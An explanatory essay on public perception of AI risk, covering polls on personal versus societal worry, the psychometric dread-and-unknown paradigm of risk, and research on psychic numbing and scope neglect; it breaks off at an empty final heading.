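# Why catastrophic AI risks shared by everyone are perceived differently from personal ones

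## Three gaps between personal and collective worry about AI

Risk perception is people's judgement, mostly made without calculation, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Psychologists began studying it in earnest in the 1970s, with nuclear power among the early cases. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about what AI will do to their society, and a good number worry that it could end the human race. Fewer expect it to affect them much personally, and very few treat it as an issue that decides their vote.

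AI risks can be personal, diffuse or catastrophic. A personal risk is a harm that people expect to happen to themselves or their family. For example, a translator may lose her clients to software, or a father may wire money to a scammer who has cloned his daughter's voice. A diffuse risk affects a whole population and has no identifiable victim, place or date. Convincing fake video, for instance, may reduce trust in all news. A catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill a large share of humanity or disempower them, meaning that they survive but have no further say in what happens. Extinction is the extreme case. The usual fears about AI are that a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything will escape its makers' control, or that people will use AI to build terrible weapons.

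These categories overlap. When AI takes over bookkeeping, the risk is personal for the bookkeeper but diffuse for the country, where people know only that some number of jobs will be lost. A catastrophic risk is usually diffuse until the catastrophe happens, but many diffuse risks would never come close to being catastrophic.

The complaint that people "do not care enough" about AI catastrophe can refer to any of three different gaps:

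- The personal-societal gap is the difference between how worried people are for themselves and how worried they are for society.
- The scale gap is the failure of concern to rise in proportion to the number of people a danger would harm.
- The priority gap is the difference between saying one is worried about a danger and ranking it among the issues that decide one's vote or action.

A person can have one of these gaps without the others. A retired teacher might think AI will wreck society, expect to be fine herself, and still base her vote on the issue. She has a wide personal-societal gap but no priority gap. Her neighbour has a scale gap if he worries equally for himself and for the country, but is no more alarmed by a threat to a billion people than by a threat to a million. Evidence for one gap is therefore not evidence for another. Most opinion polls on AI provide evidence about the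 personal-societal gap, and some about the priority gap. Few provide evidence about the scale gap, because measuring it requires varying the number of victims while holding everything else fixed.

### More worry for society than for oneself

Survey evidence suggests that most people worry about AI's effects on society at least as much as its effects on themselves, which counts against the idea that they are simply selfish. *Study Report*, written by Travis M. for Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools on reasoning, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 US adults. Participants answered two general questions about how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. 43% gave a higher rating for society than for themselves, 54% gave both the same rating, and only 2.4%, about ten people, gave a higher rating for themselves.

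That last figure means that more than half the sample showed no gap, though the true share may be lower because a short rating scale hides small differences. The participants came from an online recruitment platform and were not a random sample of the country. But the lopsidedness is hard to explain by sampling, and participants answered the two questions before any description of particular dangers, so the study's own material cannot have primed their answers.

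Larger surveys found gaps in the same direction. For *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative panel of 5,119 adults in February 2026 about AI's likely impact over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens similar questions.

| Survey | Answer | For society | For oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
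| Travis M. | High concern about AI's effects | 55% | 35% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Impact will be negative | 40% | 31% |
| YouGov | Effects will be negative | 46% | 28% |
| YouGov | AI will have "a lot" of effect | 61% | 19% |

The last row suggests that much of the gap comes from people expecting AI to have a big effect on society and a modest one on themselves. In the YouGov data, 31% expect good effects for society and 31% expect them for their own lives. Fewer people expect bad effects for themselves than for society, and correspondingly more answer "neither positive nor negative" or "not sure". On these numbers, many people who foresee harm to society expect to be more or less unaffected themselves, rather than to benefit. Pew respondents were slightly more optimistic about their own prospects, with 23% expecting a positive impact on themselves against 16% for society. The gap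 varies surprisingly little with age. Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than older adults on both counts, but in every age group the negative share is nine to eleven points higher for society than for oneself.

The contrast is starkest for work. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. Seventy percent thought advances in AI were likely to reduce "the number of job opportunities for people". Among those with a job, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI "may make your job obsolete", and 48% were not concerned at all.

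All adults answered the question about job opportunities, while only employed people answered the one about their own jobs. This difference doesn't matter much, because white-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%) expected fewer jobs about as often as everyone else did. A more serious problem is that the first question was about what people expected and the second was about what concerned them, and people can expect something without being concerned about it. The YouGov survey measured concern in both cases and still found a gap, with 76% of respondents concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 36% of workers concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut. The gap was smaller between the country and workers' own industries. While 64% of respondents expected fewer jobs in the United States, 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry.

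None of this proves that anyone is mistaken. A worker can believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs and reasonably expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who forecast a decline would be right, and four workers in five would keep their jobs.

Americans also worry about AI's effects on their own lives. In the same March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 55% said AI would harm their everyday lives more than it would help, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. In the Clearer Thinking study, scams and manipulation, which affect people individually, ranked second among 16 specific worries, behind misinformation. Superintelligence, the study's term for AI that outperforms humans in essentially all domains, was not among the top eight, although Travis M. cautions that most of the items below the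 top three are too close together to rank firmly. People worry more about society than about themselves, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on which harm the pollster names.

Concern about the largest harm is also widespread. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). That is more than twice the share of workers who were concerned in March about AI making their own jobs obsolete, whereas a selfish public would have been more concerned about their jobs.

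The 73% should not be treated as a fixed quantity, though. In the spring, 45% told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth", and 18% were unsure. Opinion may have shifted by September, because public warnings about rogue AI agents came shortly before that poll. But the September question was also easier to agree with, since it asked about a threat to survival rather than the end of the human race and included the phrase "could potentially". The September poll was conducted by telephone, while the spring poll was online and let respondents tick "not sure". These two polls cannot show how much of the difference is real change.

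It also takes little effort to tell an interviewer that one is concerned. The priority gap is the difference between voicing concern about AI and ranking it among the most important issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

### Extinction as a personal risk

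The terms "society" and "oneself" suggest two separate victims. That is reasonable for job losses but not for extinction, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that someone believes there is a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years. The number is only an assumption, picked to make the arithmetic easy. Extinction spares nobody, so this person must also accept at least a 10% chance of dying from AI within ten years:

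P(AI kills me) = P(AI kills everyone) + P(AI kills me but not everyone)

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of death is at least as high as the chance of extinction. No amount of luck, skill or money can bring it below that. Job loss has no such minimum, so a worker can consistently expect the number of jobs to fall and expect to keep her own.

A yearly figure makes this risk easier to compare with familiar dangers. If the risk *r* is the same every year, the chance of getting through all ten years is (1 − *r*)^10, which must equal 0.9. Solving for *r* gives 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.0105, which is roughly 1% a year.

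*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts that year's US traffic deaths at 36,640. In a population of roughly 340 million, that is about 0.011% per person, or one in 9,300. By his own estimate, our imagined believer's risk from AI is nearly a hundred times the average American's risk of dying in traffic.

An estimate far below 10% can still imply a personal risk that people would normally guard against. The average risk of dying on the road is a little over 0.1% over ten years, and people wear seat belts and pay for airbags to reduce it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within the decade at one in a thousand, which most people would call negligible, faces by their own estimate a personal risk about as large as that of traffic. At one in a hundred, the risk is some nine times larger than that of traffic.

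The comparison has limits. The road figure is an average over people with very different risks, from habitual drunk drivers to people who hardly leave the house, whereas extinction would kill them all. The calculation leaves out disempowerment, which people would survive. The comparison also depends on when people expect extinction to happen. Someone who expects AI to end humanity in 200 years can worry a great deal about the species and, correctly, not worry about their own safety. YouGov's question about the end of the human race gave no date, so some respondents may have been thinking of a time long after their own deaths.

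The sum leaves out everyone else who would die. A heart condition with a 1% yearly chance of killing the patient is exactly as dangerous to the patient as a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Any further concern that extinction deserves comes from the billions of other people who would die and the descendants who would never be born. The scale gap is about whether that further concern grows with the number of people at risk or stops growing early on.

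People who have extinction in mind can reasonably rate the risk from AI as higher for society than for themselves, since the loss of everyone includes their own death and a great deal more. But someone who thinks extinction within the decade is a real possibility can't easily justify feeling in no personal danger, because their own chance of dying in that time is at least as high as the chance of extinction.

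The number of such people is uncertain. A direct test would ask respondents how likely they think human extinction from AI is in the next ten years, then how likely they think it is that AI will kill them in the same period. The second answer should never be lower than the first. Published polls offer rougher evidence. In the YouGov survey, 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot. A person can consistently be concerned about extinction without expecting a large effect on their own life if they think extinction is unlikely or far off. Still, the gap suggests that many people don't feel the risk of human extinction as a risk to themselves.

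### Explanations and disputes

There are four main explanations of why this might be so. The first is that people's fear of a hazard depends more on how terrifying and new it is, and how much control they feel they have over it, than on the expected number of deaths. The second is that feelings do not grow in proportion to the numbers, so a threat to billions moves people hardly more than a threat to hundreds. The third is that catastrophe seems remote, unlikely or somebody else's problem, even to people who accept that it could happen. The fourth comes from sceptics, who reply that there may be no error to explain, because giving AI catastrophe a low priority can be reasonable, or because the gap is partly a result of how pollsters ask their questions.

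Three questions about these explanations remain open. Psychologists disagree about whether people fear larger disasters more when the probability and other features are the same. It is unclear whether people who worry about AI but rank it below other concerns put less pressure on politicians to oversee it. Researchers also don't yet know what narrows the gap between personal and collective worry, or whether opinions changed by a message, an accident or a lost job stay changed.

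## The view that the kind of danger decides how much it is feared

The idea that people care more about the kind of danger than about its death toll came out of disputes over nuclear power and other technologies in the 1960s and 1970s, when the public's fears puzzled industrialists and regulators.

Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), tried to work out how much risk a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. He inferred this from the risks people already lived with, assuming that society had found acceptable balances by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, summarise his two main conclusions. Acceptable risk grew roughly with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as risky. And for the same benefit, the public would accept about 1,000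 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary one, such as eating food preservatives. Together, these imply that an involuntary activity would have to be ten times as beneficial as a voluntary one before people tolerated the same risk from it, since ten is the cube root of 1,000.

People may live with a risk because they don't know about it or can't get rid of it, in which case its existence doesn't show what they accept. This concern led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues to ask people directly what level of risk was acceptable in their 1978 study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* In half of their judgements, participants said an activity should be safer than it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already settled on acceptable levels of risk.

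### How the map is made

The 1978 study founded the psychometric paradigm, the research programme that explains perceived risk by having people rate many hazards on qualities such as dread, control and familiarity. Its participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, and their paper, *What makes risk acceptable?*, describes the method from start to finish.

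Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Some ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. One scale ran from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill large numbers at once. Another ran from risks people had learned to live with calmly to risks they dreaded "on the level of a gut reaction".

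Averaging the ratings over participants gives a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each quality. Many of the columns are correlated, so together they contain much less information than nine unrelated columns would. In 2013 the correlation between involuntary exposure and controllability was −0.80, meaning that people usually thought they had little control over risks that others imposed on them. Ratings of how well scientists understand a risk and how well the people exposed to it understand it had a correlation of 0.85.

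Factor analysis summarizes the ratings of the nine qualities with a smaller number of factors. In the version used here, the first factor is the weighted combination of ratings that varies most from hazard to hazard. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A quality's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the quality's variation that the factor accounts for. Controllability, for example, had loadings of −0.34 and −0.88. Their squares are 0.12 and 0.77, so the two factors together account for about nine tenths of the differences in how controllable the hazards seemed. Across all nine qualities, they account for 84% of the variation.

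Researchers name each factor by looking at which qualities load heavily on it. In 2013, one factor, unknown risk, combined newness, delayed effects and poor understanding among both scientists and the people exposed. The other, dread risk, combined gut-level dread, lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential to kill many at once. The 1978 team had called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The newer names came in with later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which presented such studies as a way to anticipate how the public will respond to hazards. Each hazard has a score on both factors, and plotting one score against the other gives the map.

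### Cars and nuclear power

Motor vehicles and nuclear power sit far apart on it. These are their average ratings in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study:

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | voluntary | involuntary | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 2.1 | 3.6 |
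| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Newness | new | old | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Dread | calm | dread | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Severity | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although motor vehicles kill far more people every year. The two had similar benefit scores (58 and 60), so low perceived benefit does not explain nuclear power's higher risk score.

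Lay people seem to mean something wider by "risk" than the number of people a hazard kills each year. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the original team, compared risk judgements with technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. Experts' judgements followed the estimates so closely that "risk" and "annual deaths" seemed to mean the same thing to them, while lay people's judgements followed them only moderately. Slovic and colleagues report that lay people's own estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical ones, so ignorance of the death toll can't be the whole explanation.

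Beliefs about how many people a disaster would kill are a rival explanation. In *Rating the Risks*, participants also estimated how many more people each hazard would kill in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official US reactor safety study of the time put the prompt deaths from the worst credible accident at 3,300. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths may rate nuclear power as very risky while judging risk only by deaths, and *Rating the Risks* suggested that disaster potential might explain the whole discrepancy for nuclear power. But a year with 100,000 nuclear deaths would have to occur more than one year in three for the average to match today's US road toll of about 36,600 a year. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier than cars is either very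 pessimistic about the odds or, more plausibly, gives a possible disaster extra weight because it is a disaster.

Large disasters have little bearing on how people judge most of the other hazards, and there the qualities explain more of the perceived risk. Ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap is to be fatal, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgements of two of the lay groups almost perfectly. The best evidence for the paradigm is that it needs only a few ratings to reproduce an ordering that death statistics reproduce poorly. The ordering has also lasted, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the risk judgements of 1978 and 2013, despite 35 years of new safety rules, new media and changes in the hazards themselves.

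### What the map predicts for AI

AI was not among the 30 items, but human extinction caused by AI would probably be rated at or near the bad end of every scale, as nuclear power was in the 1979 ratings. Nobody would choose to face it, and no personal skill would protect anyone from it. It has never happened, scientists disagree about it, and it would kill an enormous number of people at once.

Losing one's job to AI is a different kind of danger from a shared catastrophe. It happens to people one by one, it isn't fatal, and people have long lost work to machines. Many workers also think they can avoid it. On the control scale, people rate how far a person can escape harm "by personal skill or diligence", and a confident accountant might think about automation in those terms.

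So the paradigm predicts that people will fear an AI catastrophe more than AI's personal harms, and will want strict regulation of it. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the rules they favoured. The first half of the prediction fits the Quinnipiac polls, in which concern about human survival was far more common than workers' concern about their own jobs. It fits the priority gap less well, since a participant can rate every item a 7, while a voter asked to name two top issues must leave out all the others.

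Of the three features that ought to make AI frightening, catastrophic potential has the strongest support, and novelty has surprisingly little. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, hazards that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, but those that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky, by about the same amount. Participants rated handguns, smoking and police work, all familiar, among the riskiest hazards. When the researchers held the other eight qualities fixed, newer hazards did seem riskier, but so did more controllable ones, which contradicts the theory. The result for control probably shouldn't count for much, because it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one quality when nine are closely correlated and there are only 30 hazards. Still, the argument that a lack of control increases fear rests on control's place in the dread factor rather than on any separate effect.

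Novelty may matter more when something goes wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. Even so, it led to stricter regulation, costlier construction and reduced operation of reactors around the world. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to people taking the reactor's unexpected failure as a sign that nobody understood reactors well enough. A bus skidding on ice doesn't raise the same doubt about buses, because people already know it can happen.

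To test the idea, researchers asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people in each of 30 hazardous activities, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents to come. The warning ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. Here unknown risk had the stronger correlation, which suggests that poor understanding of a technology may add little to people's fear of it in ordinary times but greatly magnify their reaction to its first accidents. The students were only imagining those accidents, though, and people may react differently to a real one.

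The prediction about regulation has also lost some support. In 1978 participants wanted larger safety improvements for the hazards they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlations had fallen to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of 30 hazards. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, yet on average thought their level of risk about acceptable. Those who had judged risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. These answers suggest that the question was too hard to answer sensibly. It asked how many times safer or riskier an activity should be, and people in Fox-Glassman and Weber's pilot had already found it taxing. Even so, the evidence linking fear to the wish for regulation now comes mainly from the older studies.

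Perceptions of a hazard can also change over time. In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013, it ranked only tenth out of 30 on unknown risk but remained the most dreaded item, though both samples were too small to measure such shifts precisely. Daily use of chatbots could likewise make AI more familiar without reducing people's dread of losing control of it.

### How people rate AI

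For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do, and each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales. Each scenario therefore received about 235 public ratings and about 25 expert ratings. The scales covered how likely the scenario was within ten years, how risky it was for the participant and for society, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

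Experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. When judging whether a scenario was good or bad, the public gave risk half as much weight as usefulness, and experts gave it a third as much. This is a problem for the view that the kind of danger decides people's attitudes to AI. Many people find AI useful, and judging by these results, that has a large influence on their opinion of it.

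The survey by Brauner and colleagues mostly measured how people weigh AI's uses and social effects, so it is limited evidence about how they see catastrophe. Its scenarios ranged over health care, art, jobs and warfare. In one, AI regards humans as a threat, which is close to the usual fear of a system escaping its makers' control but doesn't involve anyone dying. The overall results pool such scenarios with everyday ones, like AI creating many jobs. Brauner and colleagues built on the psychometric approach but did not ask about dread, control or the number of people who might die, so their ratings can't place AI on the dread and unknown axes. The survey also predates the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

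In the study, ratings of personal risk and of risk to society were so strongly correlated, across all topics and in both groups, that the researchers dropped the societal ratings from their analysis. The published risk scores are therefore scores for personal risk. The correlation suggests that people who find a scenario threatening to society tend to find it threatening to themselves as well, but it doesn't show that they rate the two risks equally. If everyone rated every scenario exactly one point riskier for society than for themselves, the correlation would still be perfect.

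### Whether the qualities belong together

Factor analysis can only group the qualities that researchers ask about, and people may not have those qualities in mind when they compare dangers. In work that Slovic and colleagues describe, Johnson and Tversky asked participants how similar pairs of hazards were, and the results differed from those of the factor analysis. Participants grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suggested that resemblance also guides reactions to new dangers, and that some of the fear of nuclear power may be fear of nuclear weapons. If they are right, the public's fear of AI may depend on whether a new system reminds people of a search engine or a killer robot, which a set of nine scales could miss.

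The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different criticism in 1982, arguing that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that decide which dangers a society worries about. Their argument fits AI well, since there has been no AI catastrophe. Brauner and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts' public statements can amplify fears of existential threats from AI without an actual disaster. Slovic and his colleagues replied to such critics that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it cannot answer every question. That is fair, but while the ratings can describe what makes AI frightening to people who have heard the warnings, they can't show how much of the fear would exist without them.

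Lack of control matters most to the argument about AI, but it has not consistently belonged to the same factor. It loaded mainly on the unknown factor in 1978 and mainly on the dread factor in 2013. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, examined how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. The core qualities of each original factor stayed together in all four cases: catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences in the dread factor, and being unknown to the public and to scientists in the unknown factor.

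Part of the disagreement may come from method. The 1978 and 2013 analyses compared the average ratings of 30 hazards, while the newer study analysed each disease or vaccine separately and so compared different people's ratings of it. The two methods need not produce the same factors. But the newer result still affects the prediction for AI, because if control is a separate dimension from dread, researchers can't assume that a person who feels helpless about AI also dreads it. Some people may stop thinking about AI because they feel that nothing they do will make any difference.

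### Differences between people

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish researcher, is the paradigm's best-known critic within psychology. He objected that its factors explain little of the variation in how risky individuals think a hazard is, and argued that the strong correlations come from averaging people's ratings. Suppose everybody rates nuclear power as both more dreadful and riskier than bicycles, but the people who dread nuclear power most don't rate it any riskier than others do. Nuclear power will have the higher average for both dread and risk, but knowing how much someone dreads it won't help predict how risky they think it is.

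Slovic and colleagues had found something similar in their own data. They reanalyzed the ratings of 95 lay people, calculating correlations across individuals separately for each of 30 hazards. Control, newness, voluntariness and the other milder qualities had almost no relationship with perceived risk. Catastrophic potential had an average correlation of 0.11, or about 1% of the variation between people. Dread and severity were more strongly related to perceived risk. Dread had a correlation of at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and severity reached that level for 22. The team called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

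They also gave reasons to expect low figures. Careless answers and personal habits in using a rating scale cancel out in an average but not in one person's ratings. And if everyone in a group dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some are more worried than others, even if it is what frightens them all. Gardner and colleagues got around the second problem by recruiting 367 people who were likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Comparing these people, they found many of the same relationships between risk and its qualities that earlier studies had found by comparing hazards.

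The objection is sound, but how much it weakens the view depends on the question. The map is meant for comparing hazards, so it suits the question of why an AI catastrophe worries the public more than AI fraud does. It is a poor guide to why one person worries about AI and another doesn't, where other factors may matter more. Brauner and colleagues cite Sjöberg's work on hazards such as nuclear waste as evidence that attitudes and moral values matter more than cognitive factors.

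Sjöberg also argued that people's demand for action against a hazard depends more on the severity of its consequences than on how risky they judge it to be. If so, people might want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe even if they didn't think it likely or feel any particular dread, as long as they believed it would be terrible. That would be rather encouraging for those who want more oversight. The results for individuals fit this loosely, since severity was related to perceived risk for more hazards than dread was, although perceived risk is not the same as demand for action.

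The paradigm's severity scale measures how likely a mishap is to be fatal, not how many people it would kill. Participants in 2013 rated the severity of mountain climbing at 5.1 out of 7 and that of nuclear power at 5.7. The scale for how many people a hazard kills at once shows a larger difference, with mountain climbing at 2.9 and nuclear power at 6.0, but it also stops at 7. Human extinction could score at most one point higher than nuclear power on that scale, so the ratings would barely distinguish it from a reactor accident.

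## The view that feeling does not keep pace with numbers

Some psychologists who study reactions to mass death think that feeling has an upper limit, and that nobody can raise it as easily as a researcher can add points to a rating scale. If they are right, people may believe that AI could kill everyone and feel hardly more about it than about a far smaller disaster.

The idea began with survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. In 1967 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the term "psychic numbing" for the way their feelings shut down. They recalled that they very quickly "ceased to feel". The numbness was useful, because rescue workers could hardly have carried on if they had taken in the full horror.

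Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, adapted the term "numbing" to people who had not witnessed mass death. They proposed that people judge death tolls much as they judge the brightness of lights, noticing a small change when there is little to begin with and missing the same change when there is a lot. They called this "psychophysical numbing" to distinguish it from Lifton's emotional kind. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic returned to emotion to explain why people who go to great lengths to rescue one child have repeatedly ignored genocide. He argued that death tolls, however large, fail to arouse the feeling that would make people act. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so any numbness about one must be of this later kind, in which the feeling never arises.

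### Three different curves

If every life counts equally, a graph of people's concern against the number of deaths is a straight line, and twice as many deaths cause twice the concern. Slovic also considers a line that bends upwards, because a very large loss can destroy a whole community as well as the individuals in it. Extinction would be the extreme case. He argues that people's actual feelings follow neither line, but the research on numbing contains three different claims about what they do instead.

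Diminishing sensitivity means that each further death adds less concern than the one before, though total concern keeps rising.

Scope neglect means that people place nearly the same value on solving a problem whatever its size. That value jumps as soon as there is any problem, then barely changes as the problem grows.

Compassion collapse means that total concern falls as the number of victims rises. In Slovic's sketch, feeling is strongest for a single victim, begins to weaken at two, and collapses at some larger number that has become "a statistic". *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also distinguishes compassion that levels off from compassion that decreases.

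The differences matter to anyone trying to warn people about a risk. Doubling the death toll in a campaign leaflet increases support slightly if sensitivity diminishes, has no effect under scope neglect, and reduces support if compassion collapses.

### From one death to eight billion

A power function can represent all three claims:

v(N) = N^a

In the formula v = N^*a*, N is the number of deaths and v is the feeling they arouse, as a multiple of the feeling aroused by one death. If the exponent *a* is 1, every life counts equally. If *a* is between 0 and 1, each additional death adds less feeling than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. If *a* is 0, v is 1 for any number of deaths, which is complete scope neglect. If *a* is negative, feeling falls as deaths rise.

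With *a* = 0.3, ten times the deaths yields about twice the feeling, because 10^0.3 is 1.995.

| Deaths | Equal value per life | Feeling if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 63 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 501 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 935 |

The death of everyone alive arouses 935 times as much feeling as one death, though it would have to arouse eight billion times as much for each death to count equally. The last billion deaths, which turn a catastrophe into extinction, add only about 37 times the feeling of one death. The 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima, taken on their own, would arouse nearly as much, at 35 times.

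Even on a curve of this shape, extinction arouses more feeling than any lesser disaster, so diminishing sensitivity alone can't explain why someone would care less about the end of humanity than about a plane crash if both were certain. It has more effect when extinction is only a possibility. If people multiply the feeling by the probability, which is probably too generous an assumption, a 1% chance of extinction arouses about 9 units, as much as the certain deaths of some 1,700 people. If every life counts equally, that chance is as bad as 80 million certain deaths.

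The exponent of 0.3 is an illustration, but it is close to a measured value. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report an experiment in which people's judgements of how large various wars were followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32. (They add that a war with nine times the deaths therefore seemed about three times as large, but 0.32 implies only about twice.) When participants saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which means each death counted almost equally. So the curve depends on how the casualties are presented. These were also judgements of size, and someone can judge correctly that one war was far larger than another without feeling any worse about it.

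### Refugees in two camps

In the summer of 1994, when refugees from Rwanda were dying of cholera in neighbouring Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials of a small developing country considering several programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a programme to improve roads and another to create jobs, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6 on which positive numbers favoured the refugees. On average, they slightly preferred saving the refugees to roads and jobs when the camp was small (0.45), but slightly preferred roads and jobs when it was large (−0.20). When a final question asked in which camp it was better to save lives, about 44% chose the smaller one and 42% had no preference.

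The power function predicts a difference in this direction. If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, and *a* is 0.3, saving 4,500 people relieves about ten times as much feeling in the small camp as in the large one. But the students may not have felt this difference, and may simply have compared the share of people saved, which was 41% in the small camp and 2% in the large one.

A second experiment helps a little to separate these readings. The researchers asked 162 students about sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 in small camps and 4.54 in large ones, and they would have sent it 93% of the time to small camps but only 59% to large ones. (The analysis left out the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.) The students also rated the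 plane as more beneficial when other aid already met much of a camp's need than when it met very little (5.73 versus 5.27), even though the plane met the same share of the need in both cases. Diminishing sensitivity predicts this, because the curve is steepest where the fewest deaths remain to be prevented. But the difference was small, and the amount of other aid did not reliably affect whether the students would send the plane.

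In the third experiment, 165 students played the head of a charitable foundation and stated how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required more lives when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Taken literally, these answers mean that they would fund a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the rarer disease but reject one that saved 90,000 from the more common disease.

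Much of this numbness disappeared when the same students ranked three treatments side by side and could see how many lives each would save. Most put the treatment that saved the most lives first, and only 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved. People can evidently use the numbers when they can compare them.

### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known evidence for scope neglect came out of a legal dispute. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989, Exxon faced claims for damage to nature that had no market price. Economists were proposing to value such damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, and Exxon funded research into whether this method worked. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 adults in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read about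 waterfowl that die when they land on ponds of waste oil, and wrote down the most their household would pay to cover the ponds with wire nets. One group read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000.

After the researchers removed protest answers, extreme values and blanks, the average amounts were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups. With an exponent of 0.3, a hundredfold increase in deaths should have raised $80 to about $318. The actual increase, to $88, implies an exponent of about 0.02 and was too small to distinguish from chance.

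Exxon stood to gain from a result that discredited the method, though Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A better reason for caution is that each respondent saw only one number. A shopper who has never thought about waterfowl cannot know whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people in this position picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, whatever the number of birds, and put a price on that picture. But Desvousges and colleagues did not measure feelings, and they wrote that their study did not establish the cause.

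### One child or millions

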